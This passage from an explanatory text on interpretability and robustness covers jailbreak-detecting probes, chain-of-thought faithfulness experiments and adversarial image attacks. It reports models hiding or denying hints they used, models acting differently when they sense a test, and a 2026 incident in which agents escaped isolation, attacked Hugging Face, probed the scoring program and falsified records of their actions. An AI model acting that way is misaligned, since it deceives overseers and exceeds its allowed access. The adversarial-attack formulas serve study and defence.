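An imperfect account of a model's features could still be useful. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that if sparse autoencoders were going to help with ambitious goals, they should already do something that simpler tools couldn't. They chose the task of detecting harmful requests to a chat model, including requests disguised by a *jailbreak*, wording designed to get past a model's refusals.

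The simpler tool was a *linear probe*, which computes a weighted sum of the model's activations, $w \cdot h + b$, with weights fitted to examples that people have labelled harmful or harmless. The other probe used only a few features from a sparse autoencoder. The team expected this restriction to help on new data, because a probe with few inputs is less likely to fit coincidental patterns in the training examples.

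They trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks that hadn't appeared in training. Some harmless prompts looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters. The results went against the autoencoders:

- The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new data.
- A probe with a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training examples.
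- A probe with about 20 features did well on data like the training data, but distinctly worse on the new data.
- Further training of the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half of the gap to the linear probe.

The autoencoder had apparently lost some of the information needed to detect harmful intent. The team trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's copy of the activations, with every feature available, and it also did worse on the new data. The model may have no single concept of harmful intent for the autoencoder to find, but that would not explain the probe's result. The team gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority but kept them as a tool.

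*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a conference paper from the same year, reached a similar conclusion across many datasets. Autoencoder features sometimes performed best on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods did not consistently improve results.

But a probe can only look for something that people have already labelled, and it doesn't explain how the model uses what the probe finds. The DeepMind team's autoencoders revealed formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts that nobody had asked about, such as whether a prompt ended with brackets. A probe could have used these differences as a shortcut. The team removed them before the comparison, which may have helped the linear probe. The team also thought it could have found the problem in other ways given more time.

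### Several circuits for one behaviour

More than one circuit in a network may copy its behaviour perfectly. Suppose a network contains both of the staircase networks from earlier, the sum network and the difference network, and adds their outputs. It gives 2 when exactly one switch is up and 0 otherwise, so it is right on all four settings. Either half still classifies every setting correctly if the other is deleted. Depending on which half they delete, researchers could report with equal justification that the network works by adding the switches or by subtracting them.

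Neither circuit reliably predicts the whole network's output on other inputs. With one switch fully up and the other at 0.7, each circuit outputs 0.3, which counts as "off", but the whole network outputs 0.6, which counts as "on".

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) borrow a term from statistics for this problem, calling an explanation *identifiable* if it is the only one that meets the accepted standards. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each on exclusive-or, the staircase task, and checked every candidate explanation instead of searching for a single good one.

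Researchers tried the two main approaches to interpreting a network's computations. The first is to find a circuit and then interpret it. Many different circuits reproduced the network's answers without error, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations in terms of logical operations such as "and" and "or".

The second approach starts with an algorithm and looks for it inside the network, using a stricter test. The researcher runs the network on one input, replaces some internal activations with those from another input, and checks whether the output matches what the algorithm would give if its corresponding variable were changed in the same way. The algorithm passes if the outputs match for every such swap. Méloux and colleagues tested only two algorithms for exclusive-or, and both passed, each in several places in the network.

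Méloux and colleagues fixed both the behaviour to explain and the kind of simplification allowed, so their explanations compete with each other, unlike a doctor's and a physicist's explanations of the same fall, which can both be good. Their networks were tiny, however, and fewer explanations might fit a large model because it does more complicated things. Nobody can check this by listing all the candidates, and finding even one smallest circuit is computationally hard in the worst case.

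Published research has also produced rival explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe two teams whose accounts of the same model both seemed valid but were inconsistent with each other. They recommend preferring explanations that are simple, are hard to adjust to fit contrary data, and succeed on data their creators hadn't seen. The last criterion would settle the staircase case quickly, since one run with a switch at 0.7 refutes both circuits.

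Méloux and colleagues also consider a more relaxed view, on which an explanation only has to predict or control the model. This view is reasonable for an engineer who wants to change a known behaviour. It is less useful to someone who wants to know what the model will do on an untried input, because explanations that have agreed so far can give different predictions there.

### What internal analysis can add to testing

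A behavioural test records only what a model outputs, so it may not distinguish a model that would behave well anywhere from one that behaves well only because it has detected signs of a test. The best recent evidence that internal analysis can tell them apart comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), which studied several Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5.

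Their tool, the *Jacobian lens*, translates activations into words that the model is disposed to produce now or later. It starts from slopes like those in the gradient method, but takes them between two layers of the network and averages them over positions in the text and over 1,000 prompts:

$$J_{\ell} = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

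Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. Multiplying an activation vector by $J_{\ell}$ estimates its usual effect on the final layer. The model's output step then converts that estimate into a score for every token. Averaging separates a general disposition to mention something from the way one particular prompt uses it.

The readouts often include words found in neither the prompt nor the reply. When the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to work out $3^2 - 2$ silently while copying a sentence about a painting, "nine" appeared in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones. They could also change what the model reported. When they asked a model to think of a sport and swapped its internal direction for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", it said "rugby".

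They then split the representation of a concept into the part that the lens can express in a few words and the remainder. The expressible part held only 6 to 7 per cent of the variation. But when they swapped that part for another concept's, the new concept appeared among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the remainder at the same strength. Gurnee and colleagues compare the expressible part to the *global workspace* of neuroscience, a shared store of information available to many processes in the brain. They take no position on whether the models have experiences.

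During some safety tests, the lens produced words such as "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed those representations, the models sometimes showed harmful tendencies that the ordinary test had missed. Removing a representation could itself disturb a model, so the harmful outputs don't establish how it would act in a real situation, but they are still good reason to doubt the original passing result.

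In another experiment, the lens produced the words "secretly" and "trick" when applied to a model trained to write malicious code. This result is less impressive as a discovery, because the researchers already knew what the model had been trained to do.

This evidence comes from the company that makes the models. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) provide an outside commentary in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, but it grew out of several rounds of discussion with one of Anthropic's researchers, who revised their report partly in response. Readouts for openly available models are online, so other groups can test the lens. Barez and colleagues say it is still unclear whether mechanistic methods can deal with the most serious failures that behavioural methods miss, and they list false confidence from partial understanding as one of the risks.

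The lens is mostly limited to concepts that fit in a single token. Its readouts are noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and the part of the activations it can express accounts for at most 10 per cent of their total variation. A worrying word in the readout is therefore worth following up, but its absence is only weak evidence that the model isn't using the concept. In one experiment, the model had to continue a passage written in the past tense. It chose a word in the correct tense, so it must have used that information, but "past" didn't appear in the readout until the researchers asked when the events took place.

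## What a language model says about its own reasons

Asking a model why it gave an answer takes much less work than tracing its features, and the reply comes in ordinary language. Many researchers already treat such text as evidence. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used models' written reasoning also treated it as a way to interpret the model. Among the papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 did.

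What the text can reveal depends partly on when the model wrote it. A *chain of thought* is reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Given a question $x$, a model $M$ writes a chain $c$ and then an answer $y$. If someone then asks why, it writes an explanation $e$:

$$c \sim M(\cdot \mid x), \qquad y \sim M(\cdot \mid x, c), \qquad e \sim M(\cdot \mid x, c, y, \text{“why?”}).$$

Here $\sim$ means that the model draws the text from the probabilities it assigns, given everything to the right of the bar. The chain is part of the input for the answer, so it can affect the answer, whereas the explanation is generated afterwards and cannot. Neither is a record of the computation. For every token in all three texts, the network runs through all its layers and outputs only the chosen token. The question is also still part of the input when the model generates the answer, so a detail in $x$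 can change $y$ without appearing in $c$.

Lindsey and colleagues, who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, also asked the model how it had done it. Claude replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, as children are taught at school. But the graph had shown separate features for the final digit and the approximate sum. A likely reason for the mismatch is that Claude learned to explain addition from text that people wrote, but learned to add by being corrected on its answers, and nothing in training required its explanation to match its method.

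Models seem to do better on some other questions about themselves. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "soccer" for "rugby", the model's report changed along with its internal state. Kadavath and colleagues found that models can predict whether they will answer a question correctly. But a model could do this by recognising the kinds of question it usually gets wrong, without any access to how it produces an answer.

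### The hint experiment

Suppose a model answers C to a multiple-choice question. A researcher asks it again with an extra line, such as "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is (A)". If the model now answers A, the researcher checks whether its chain of thought admits that the professor's opinion played a part. Over many questions, this gives a disclosure rate:

$$\text{disclosure rate} = \frac{\text{switches to the hinted answer in which the chain admits the hint}}{\text{all switches to the hinted answer}}.$$

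A model can give different answers to the same question, so the hint doesn't cause every switch. Suppose that without a hint, a model changes its answer in 9 per cent of repeat runs, split evenly among the other three options (3 per cent to each), and that with a hint, it switches to the hinted option in 10 per cent of runs. About 3 in 10 of those switches would probably have happened anyway, and counting them as concealment would overstate how often concealment occurs.

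*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises the early results. In 2023, before companies began training models specifically to reason at length, Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to prompts, such as a pattern in the position of the correct answers or a suggestion from a supposed expert. These features changed the models' answers, but their chains of thought didn't mention them.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint, including a user's opinion, an answer attributed to the model's own previous turn, and what looked like leaked grading code. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. The chains of thought that left the hint out were longer than those that mentioned it, so lack of space is a poor explanation for the omissions. When reinforcement learning rewarded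 models for exploiting hints, they learned to use them but mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports that some reasoning models have even denied seeing a hint they had used.

Both of Chen and colleagues' models are now old. Young ran the same kind of test on 12 models whose parameters anyone can download, asking each one 498 questions seven times, once without a hint and once with each of six hints. Disclosure ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Among the hints, disclosure was lowest, at 35.5 per cent, for the one that attributed an earlier answer to the model itself. A count of keywords found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers, so someone who sees only the final answer misses most of them. Young takes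 this gap as a sign that models suppress what they have recognised. Another possible explanation is that final answers are short and leave most things out.

Anthropic claimed in its documentation for newer Claude models that these models hardly used such hints any more, which would have made the test useless. Redwood Research's *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* reports a rerun of the test on 30 models, including several from 2026, and all 30 still followed hints. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models were among those that followed wrong hints most often, and they rarely disclosed the hints. However, OpenAI releases only summaries of these models' reasoning, and the full chains may contain more. An automated research system ran the experiments, and the researcher in charge was about 85 per cent confident in the basic conclusions.

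Redwood Research could not reproduce the published figures for DeepSeek-R1, which seemed to disclose hints far more often than Chen and colleagues had found. Part of the difference may come from the judge, a second model used to classify whether each chain of thought discloses the hint. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge, R1's disclosure rate was much higher than with the older Claude 3 Opus, which gave a result close to the original 39 per cent. In Young's study, three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases also gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Readers can safely conclude that models often leave out hints that changed their answers, but a ten-point difference between rates from different studies is too small to rank two models reliably.

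### Leaving something out

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. Any short text has to leave out most of what happened in the network, so a chain of thought that omits a hint might still be accurate in what it includes.

They tested three small models with between 3 and 8 billion parameters. By the hint test, at least 80 per cent of the chains were unfaithful in every setting. They then replaced those chains with three dots and asked the models for the answer again. If the answer changed, the chain had contributed to it. The answer changed for more than 20 per cent of the supposedly unfaithful chains in many settings, and for 60 per cent in one. Further analysis showed that a hint can influence the answer through a chain that never mentions the hint. For example, the professor's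 opinion might lead the model to write down only the evidence for A, which might then lead it to answer A.

In that case the chain is a step in producing the answer, and someone checking its logic would learn something. But they wouldn't learn that the model would have argued for B if the professor had preferred B. Similarly, Eric couldn't learn whether his eyebrows affected his diagnosis from a chain that listed only his other symptoms.

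Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many chains for each question and counted how often at least one disclosed the hint. For one model and the professor hint, the figure was close to 90 per cent with 16 samples, which they interpret as evidence that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness. However, a person who asks once sees only one chain, and that chain could still be likely to omit the hint. If a model disclosed the hint in just 13 per cent of its chains, the chance of at least one disclosure in 16 would be $1 - 0.87^{16}$, or about 89 per cent. Extra samples made little difference when the hint took the form of hidden data or black squares.

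### Tasks that need written reasoning

A model can take in a hint such as "the answer is A" without writing anything down, so the hint need not appear in its chain of thought. But to plan a fraud or do a long calculation, the model may need the chain to keep track of its work. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tested this idea in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025).

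The team gave Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B mathematics problems that were too hard for them, along with clues to the answers. The problems had no multiple-choice options, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue. Some clues took work to decipher. In one, an email contains a riddle about a donkey that bites 3 inches off a piece of pasta and leaves 8, and a reply gives the answer to the problem as the riddle's solution plus 4. The model has to work out that the pasta was 11 inches long and add 4 to get 15.

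METR measured how much a model needed its chain of thought by having it interpret each clue without one. If the model gave the correct interpretation a probability of 1 per cent or less in that test, METR classed the clue as requiring written reasoning. In 21,272 runs with such clues, METR found only three where the model plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed the steps it took to interpret it.

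This standard is looser than the one in the hint experiment. In METR's example, a model has the clue "7 + 8 * 2" and writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2. It then adds 7. The chain shows the whole calculation but misstates its source, so it passes METR's relaxed test but fails the strict one, which requires the model to state that it used a clue. On the strict test, models were unreliable even with complex clues. So when a task needs written reasoning, the chain is good evidence of the steps the model took, but much weaker evidence of what prompted them.

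A model's reasoning steps may be enough for a company that wants to catch misbehaviour. METR had another model, OpenAI's o3, read the steps without seeing the clues and decide whether the solver had used one. It caught 99.3 per cent of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8 per cent of the others. Those rates would still produce many false alarms if misbehaviour were rare. With 10 bad runs in 10,000, the detector would catch all or nearly all of them, but it would also flag about 380 of the others. METR also used an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, which may have made them mention the clues more often.

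The results also depend on models not learning to leave things out of their chains of thought. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) reports that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Explaining the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running AI agents on a set of cybersecurity tasks. It had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR attempts to explain what the agents were trying to achieve.

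Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had about 1,300 transcripts, each with one agent's actions and its full chain of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They could match messages to the agents that wrote and read them. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise them, and checked what they could by hand.

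To find out why agents joined the attack, the team had Sol label the reasons expressed in 100 transcripts from the busiest hour for joining. An agent could have several reasons:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the program that scored the tasks, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
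| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be understanding the scoring program rather than stealing answers. "Motive" and "belief" are shorthand here for what the agents wrote in their reasoning. Many of the tasks were impossible as set, and the agents had already found a way to produce answers that would look correct. But they wrote that the scoring program would read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had set up no such check. Without the agents' written reasoning, it would have been hard to guess that a false belief about the scoring led to so much of their activity.

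The agents were also often frank in their reasoning. Many acknowledged that the attack was outside their task, and one wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This frankness fits METR's earlier finding, since a long attack involving hundreds of agents takes a lot of planning. The agents tried to falsify the record of their actions but made little effort to alter their chains of thought. METR isn't sure why, though it notes that OpenAI tries to avoid training models on the content of these chains.

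The evidence for the individual motives is weaker. The team had no time to inspect Sol's labels in detail, and it found it hard to distinguish wanting information about the scoring from wanting solutions. Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of Sol. METR could not rule out that some of Sol's analysis was deliberately misleading.

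Even perfect labels would cover only the reasons that agents wrote down. The share of joiners influenced by other agents' requests could be much higher than the table's figure of about a quarter, because hint experiments show that models often follow a suggestion without mentioning it. One way to check would be to rerun the same agents without the others' messages and count how many still joined. METR couldn't do this because OpenAI had deactivated the model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, even for its own researchers.

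The records were also incomplete, as the transcripts covered a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the main message board. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained actions that agents had falsified. All the cases METR found were small and obvious tests, but it might have missed better falsifications. Outsiders have less evidence than METR did, because OpenAI allowed METR to publish only 30 word-for-word excerpts from the chains.

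METR's agreement with OpenAI also excluded investigating how training had produced this behaviour. One researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why they accepted assignments from strangers, but the investigators had no mandate to check.

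## Inputs chosen to make a model err

A fraudster who looks for a small change that will get a bad loan application approved is looking for an adversarial input. To measure how well a model resists such a search, researchers first have to decide which changes the fraudster may make. They write the set of allowed changes to an input $x$ as $\Delta(x)$. The attacker then looks for the change $\delta$ in that set that makes the loss as large as possible:

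$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} L\big(f(x + \delta;\, \theta),\, y\big),$$

where $y$ is the correct answer. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the parameters, whereas an attacker leaves the parameters alone and raises the loss by adjusting the input.

For images, researchers mostly define the set of allowed changes in one of two ways. A *max-norm* limit lets every pixel value change by up to $\varepsilon$. A *Euclidean* limit restricts the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly. A standard test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, uses a max-norm limit. Each picture has 3,072 colour values between 0 and 255, and the attacker may change each value by up to 8. People hardly notice such changes, but the attacker can choose from about $10^{3780}$ versions of every picture. A model's *robust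 accuracy* is the share of test pictures that it still classifies correctly under attack.

These limits make the mathematics easier, but real attackers need not respect them. In *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin mention coin-sized stickers on objects, printed sheets attached to clothing, and coloured spectacles that fool face recognition.

### How small changes add up

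Suppose a model computes the linear score $w \cdot x + b$, and each input may change by up to $\varepsilon$. The attacker raises every input with a positive weight and lowers every input with a negative one, so that all the changes push the score in the same direction:

$$\text{largest change in the score} = \varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i|.$$

With 10,000 inputs, weights of size 0.01 and a change of 0.01 to each input, the score moves by $10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 1.0$. With 100 inputs, it moves by only 0.01.

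Random changes have much less effect because they mostly cancel out. If a coin toss decides whether each of the 10,000 inputs goes up or down by 0.01, the score typically moves by about 0.01, a hundredth of what the attacker achieves. A model can therefore pass a test that uses random noise and still be easy to attack.

Whether a shift of 1.0 changes the answer depends on the original score. The model is vulnerable when it has many inputs whose contributions largely cancel, leaving a small score. For example, if the inputs are all of size 1 and their signs are unrelated to the weights, the score is typically about 1 in size, and the attacker can reverse many decisions. If every input had the same sign as its weight, the score would be 100 and the shift would hardly matter.

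### The discovery

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a classifier give a wrong answer they had chosen. For every image they tried, they found a change that was hard to see. With such changes, a leading classifier of the time labelled every picture in one set as an ostrich.

When researchers added so much random noise to handwritten digits that they were barely readable, a neural network still classified 51 per cent of them correctly. The same network got every digit wrong when the changes were designed to make it err, though these changes were about a sixteenth of the size of the noise.

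The changes also *transferred* to other networks. Szegedy and colleagues split 60,000 digits into two halves and trained networks on each. They then took adversarial inputs designed for one network and slightly enlarged the changes. These inputs fooled a network of a different shape trained on the same half 98 per cent of the time, and a network trained on the other half 43 per cent of the time. Random noise of the same size caused errors in under 3 per cent of cases. Because of transfer, an attacker who can't see a model's parameters can train a substitute and attack that instead.

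Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial inputs lie in tiny pockets of the input space that random sampling almost never hits, even though nearly every image is close to one. This would explain why random noise is so harmless, but not why adversarial inputs transfer, since there is no obvious reason for separately trained networks to have pockets in the same places.

### Local linearity

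Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. Designers choose components such as ReLUs partly because nearly linear networks are easier to train. If a network is almost linear near an input, the attack on the linear score should work on it too, with slopes in place of weights:

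$$\delta = \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x L\big).$$

The attack needs only one calculation of the slopes. On a linear model that distinguished 3s from 7s, it raised the error rate from 1.6 to 99 per cent. On a neural network for all ten digits, it caused errors 89.4 per cent of the time, and the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6 per cent. The attack changed pixels by a quarter of the brightness range, which is visible but leaves the digits readable.

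A crude attack that works this well is good evidence that something like linearity is involved. However, *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its adversarial version do not lie in the same linear region of a network, and that the path between them crosses more regions than a path in a random direction. This refutes the strict form of the explanation. A looser form could still be true, because a line made of many short straight pieces can be nearly straight overall, and the attack only needs the slopes to keep roughly the same signs along the path.

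### High-dimensional geometry

A second explanation is that in a space with thousands of dimensions, almost every point is close to a boundary. Bastounis and colleagues illustrate this with random points on a sphere of radius 1. A point belongs to class A if its first coordinate is positive and to class B if it is negative. The squares of a point's coordinates add up to 1, so with 10,000 dimensions each square averages 1/10,000 and the first coordinate is typically about 0.01 from zero. About 95 per cent of the points lie within 0.02 of the boundary.

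In this example, though, a step across the boundary also changes the correct answer, so a perfect classifier would make no mistakes. A theorem about two spheres, one inside the other, avoids this problem, because the classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on and a small step doesn't change that. If a model misclassifies a small fixed fraction of one sphere, changes of a size proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ are enough on average to reach an error. In high dimensions, most points are therefore close to an error even when errors are rare.

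The theorem is hard to apply to photographs, which don't spread evenly over a sphere. It also covers any classifier, not just neural networks, so if photographs satisfied its assumptions, people would be vulnerable too, since they sometimes misclassify pictures. People seem to resist such changes, although nobody can run the same attack on a person, because that would require calculating how their judgement shifts with each small change to the picture. Bastounis and colleagues accept that there is a gap between the theorems and practice, but think the theorems give a plausible general explanation.

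### Too little data

A model may need more training examples to be robust than to be accurate. For example, suppose a model must separate two classes of 10,000-pixel images. In the first class, each pixel averages either +1 or −1 in a fixed pattern, and in the second class the signs are reversed. Each pixel also varies randomly around its average, with a standard deviation of 5. A simple learner flips the sign of every pixel in the second class's images, averages all its training images and uses the result as its weights.

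With one training image, the learner classifies almost every new image correctly. The score averages about 10,000 in the right direction, with a spread of about 2,500. But the learner's weights are mostly noise, and an attacker who changes every pixel by 0.5 can lower the score by about 20,000. With 100 training images, most of the noise in the weights averages out. The same attack then lowers the score by only about 5,000, so the learner still classifies nearly every image correctly.

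Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved in 2018 that, for data of this kind, one example can be enough for accuracy, while the number needed for robustness grows roughly as the square root of the number of dimensions.

Experiments partly support this explanation. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, publicly ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under attack. It includes two networks of the same design from one 2020 study, one of them trained with extra data, which raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 57 to 66 per cent. But the designers had trained both networks specifically to resist attacks. An ordinary network trained on the more than one million photographs in ImageNet has a robust accuracy of zero in the same ranking.

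### Predictive patterns that people do not notice

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that networks rely on patterns that really do predict the label but that a small change can reverse. A *feature* in their sense is any function $g$ that turns an input into a number. With two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, they call a feature useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst allowed change:

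$$\mathbb{E}\big[y \cdot g(x)\big] > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot g(x + \delta)\Big] > 0.$$

Suppose every image has one bold mark, with a value of +1 or −1, that matches the label 90 per cent of the time. It also has 10,000 faint pixels that average 0.03 in the direction of the label, with noise of standard deviation 1. If a feature's usefulness is its average value in the direction of the label, the mark's is $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$ and each pixel's is 0.03. The sum of the pixels is a much better guide than the mark, because it averages 300 in the direction of the label with a standard deviation of 100, and so has the correct sign 99.9 per cent of the time. But if an attacker can change each value by 0.06, the mark's usefulness falls only to 0.74, while each pixel's falls to −0.03, which gives the sum the wrong sign 99.9 per cent of the time.

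To find out whether real photographs contain patterns like these pixels, Ilyas and colleagues ran a relabelling experiment:

1. They took each training image, for example a dog, and picked another class as its target, such as cat.
2. They changed the image very slightly, so that an ordinary network classified it as a cat.
3. They put the altered image in a new training set with the label "cat". To a person, it still looked like a dog with the wrong label.
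4. They trained a new network on this set alone, and tested it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

If adversarial changes were meaningless quirks of the first network, the second would have learned nothing useful about real cats. The researchers chose the targets at random in one version of the experiment and by a fixed rule in another, such as labelling all dogs as "cats".

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a version of ImageNet with fewer classes |
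|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, targets by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10 per cent on CIFAR-10. With random targets, the altered images may contain slight visible hints of their new class, and a critic, Gabriel Goh, showed that such hints can account for a small part of the accuracy. The fixed rule excludes this explanation, because a network that learned from what people can see in the training images would learn the wrong classes. It would call the real dogs in the test "cats" and score close to zero.

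In a second experiment, the researchers made a training set that kept mainly the patterns used by a robust network. Ordinary training on this set produced a fairly robust network. They then built a set in the same way from an ordinary network, and training on it gave good accuracy but almost no robustness.

This account also explains why attacks transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar photographs should learn similar patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the altered images, and the designs that learned most from them were also fooled most often by transferred attacks.

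The pockets hypothesis would not have predicted these results, and linearity and geometry alone don't explain them. But adversarial inputs also have causes other than predictive patterns. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that don't transfer and that teach a new network nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls this kind "adversarial bugs" and argues that researchers should treat it separately. The patterns are also sometimes meaningful to people. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) averaged the changes computed for many networks and found recognisable shapes, including a frog.

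### Adversarial training and its cost

The most widely used defence is to train a network on attacks against itself. *Adversarial training* minimises the loss after the worst allowed change:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} L\big(f(x+\delta;\,\theta),\, y\big)\Big].$$

For each batch of examples, adversarial training first alters the inputs to make the current network err, usually by following the slope of the loss upward for several steps. It then adjusts the network's parameters to lower the loss on the altered inputs. Each adjustment changes the network, so new attacks have to be computed for every batch, which makes training much slower.

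Adversarial training reduced the error rate of Goodfellow and colleagues' digit network under their one-step attack from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. Training with random noise of the same size left the rate between 86 and 90 per cent, as the linear example would suggest. Adversarial training also reduced the error rate on ordinary digits, from 0.94 to 0.84 per cent.

On harder tasks, robust networks usually do worse on ordinary inputs. In the example of the image with the bold mark, adversarial training would make the network ignore the faint pixels, and its accuracy without an attack would fall from 99.9 to about 90 per cent. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, for data of roughly this kind, any highly accurate classifier is vulnerable to attack. This trade-off doesn't apply to all data. Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar problem in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier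 exists, but ordinary training finds an accurate one that isn't robust.

The apparent loss of accuracy from making a network robust also depends on which ordinary network it is compared with. The top network in Croce and colleagues' table for CIFAR-10 classifies 93.7 per cent of ordinary images correctly, about one point below the undefended network in the same table. But that undefended network is old, and the best have reached 99.5 per cent. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones. Where the accuracy of an ordinary network with exactly the same design was known, the robust models were on average 4 to 14 points less accurate, depending on the test. Hybrids of a robust and an ordinary network can lose less accuracy. One hybrid, MixedNUTS, reaches 95.2 per cent on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and 69.7 per cent under attack.

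Protection against one kind of change doesn't always extend to others. In a demonstration by Croce and colleagues, an undefended network correctly classified 74 per cent of images with heavy artificial fog, while three adversarially trained networks correctly classified between 22 and 39 per cent. However, adversarial training does help on average across many kinds of corruption.

### Guarantees from random noise

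Adversarial training does not prove that no allowed change to an input will make the network err. Exact solvers can prove this for small networks. Another approach is to bound how fast the output can change as the input changes, and Szegedy and colleagues calculated such a bound for each layer of the ostrich network. Multiplying their eight bounds together gives about 790,000 for the whole network. This rules out almost nothing, because it allows a change of size 0.001 in the image to move the output by as much as 790.

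*Randomised smoothing*, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter analysed in 2019, gives useful guarantees even for large networks. It runs the network on many copies of the input, each with random Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in every pixel, and returns the most common answer. Suppose the top class has a probability of at least $p_A$ under this noise and every other class has at most $p_B$. Then no change with a Euclidean size below

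$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

can alter the smoothed answer. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a normal curve.

With two classes, the formula simplifies to $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. If $\sigma$ is 0.5 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and 90 per cent of noisy copies get the same answer, the radius is $0.5 \times 1.28 = 0.64$. This is how far a flat decision boundary would be from the image if the noise carried 10 per cent of the copies across it. Boundaries of other shapes could give the same percentage, but Cohen and colleagues proved that a flat one is the worst case, so no change smaller than 0.64 can alter the majority answer.

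The guarantee holds however complicated the network is, because it depends only on the network's answers. But it applies to the smoothed classifier, which needs thousands of runs for each input and loses accuracy as the noise increases. A certified answer can still be wrong. The certified radius is also small compared with the changes used in the usual test. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8 out of 255 amounts to a Euclidean change of about 1.74. To certify that radius with $\sigma = 0.5$, the network would have to give the same answer on more than 99.9 per cent of the noisy copies.

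### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

A network may also be too small to be robust. In 2021 Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved a *law of robustness* for models that fit their training data closely. Let $n$ be the number of training examples, $d$ the number of dimensions of each input and $p$ the number of parameters. If the labels contain some noise and the model fits them better than the noise should allow, then its *Lipschitz constant*, the fastest rate at which its output can change, is at least about

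$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

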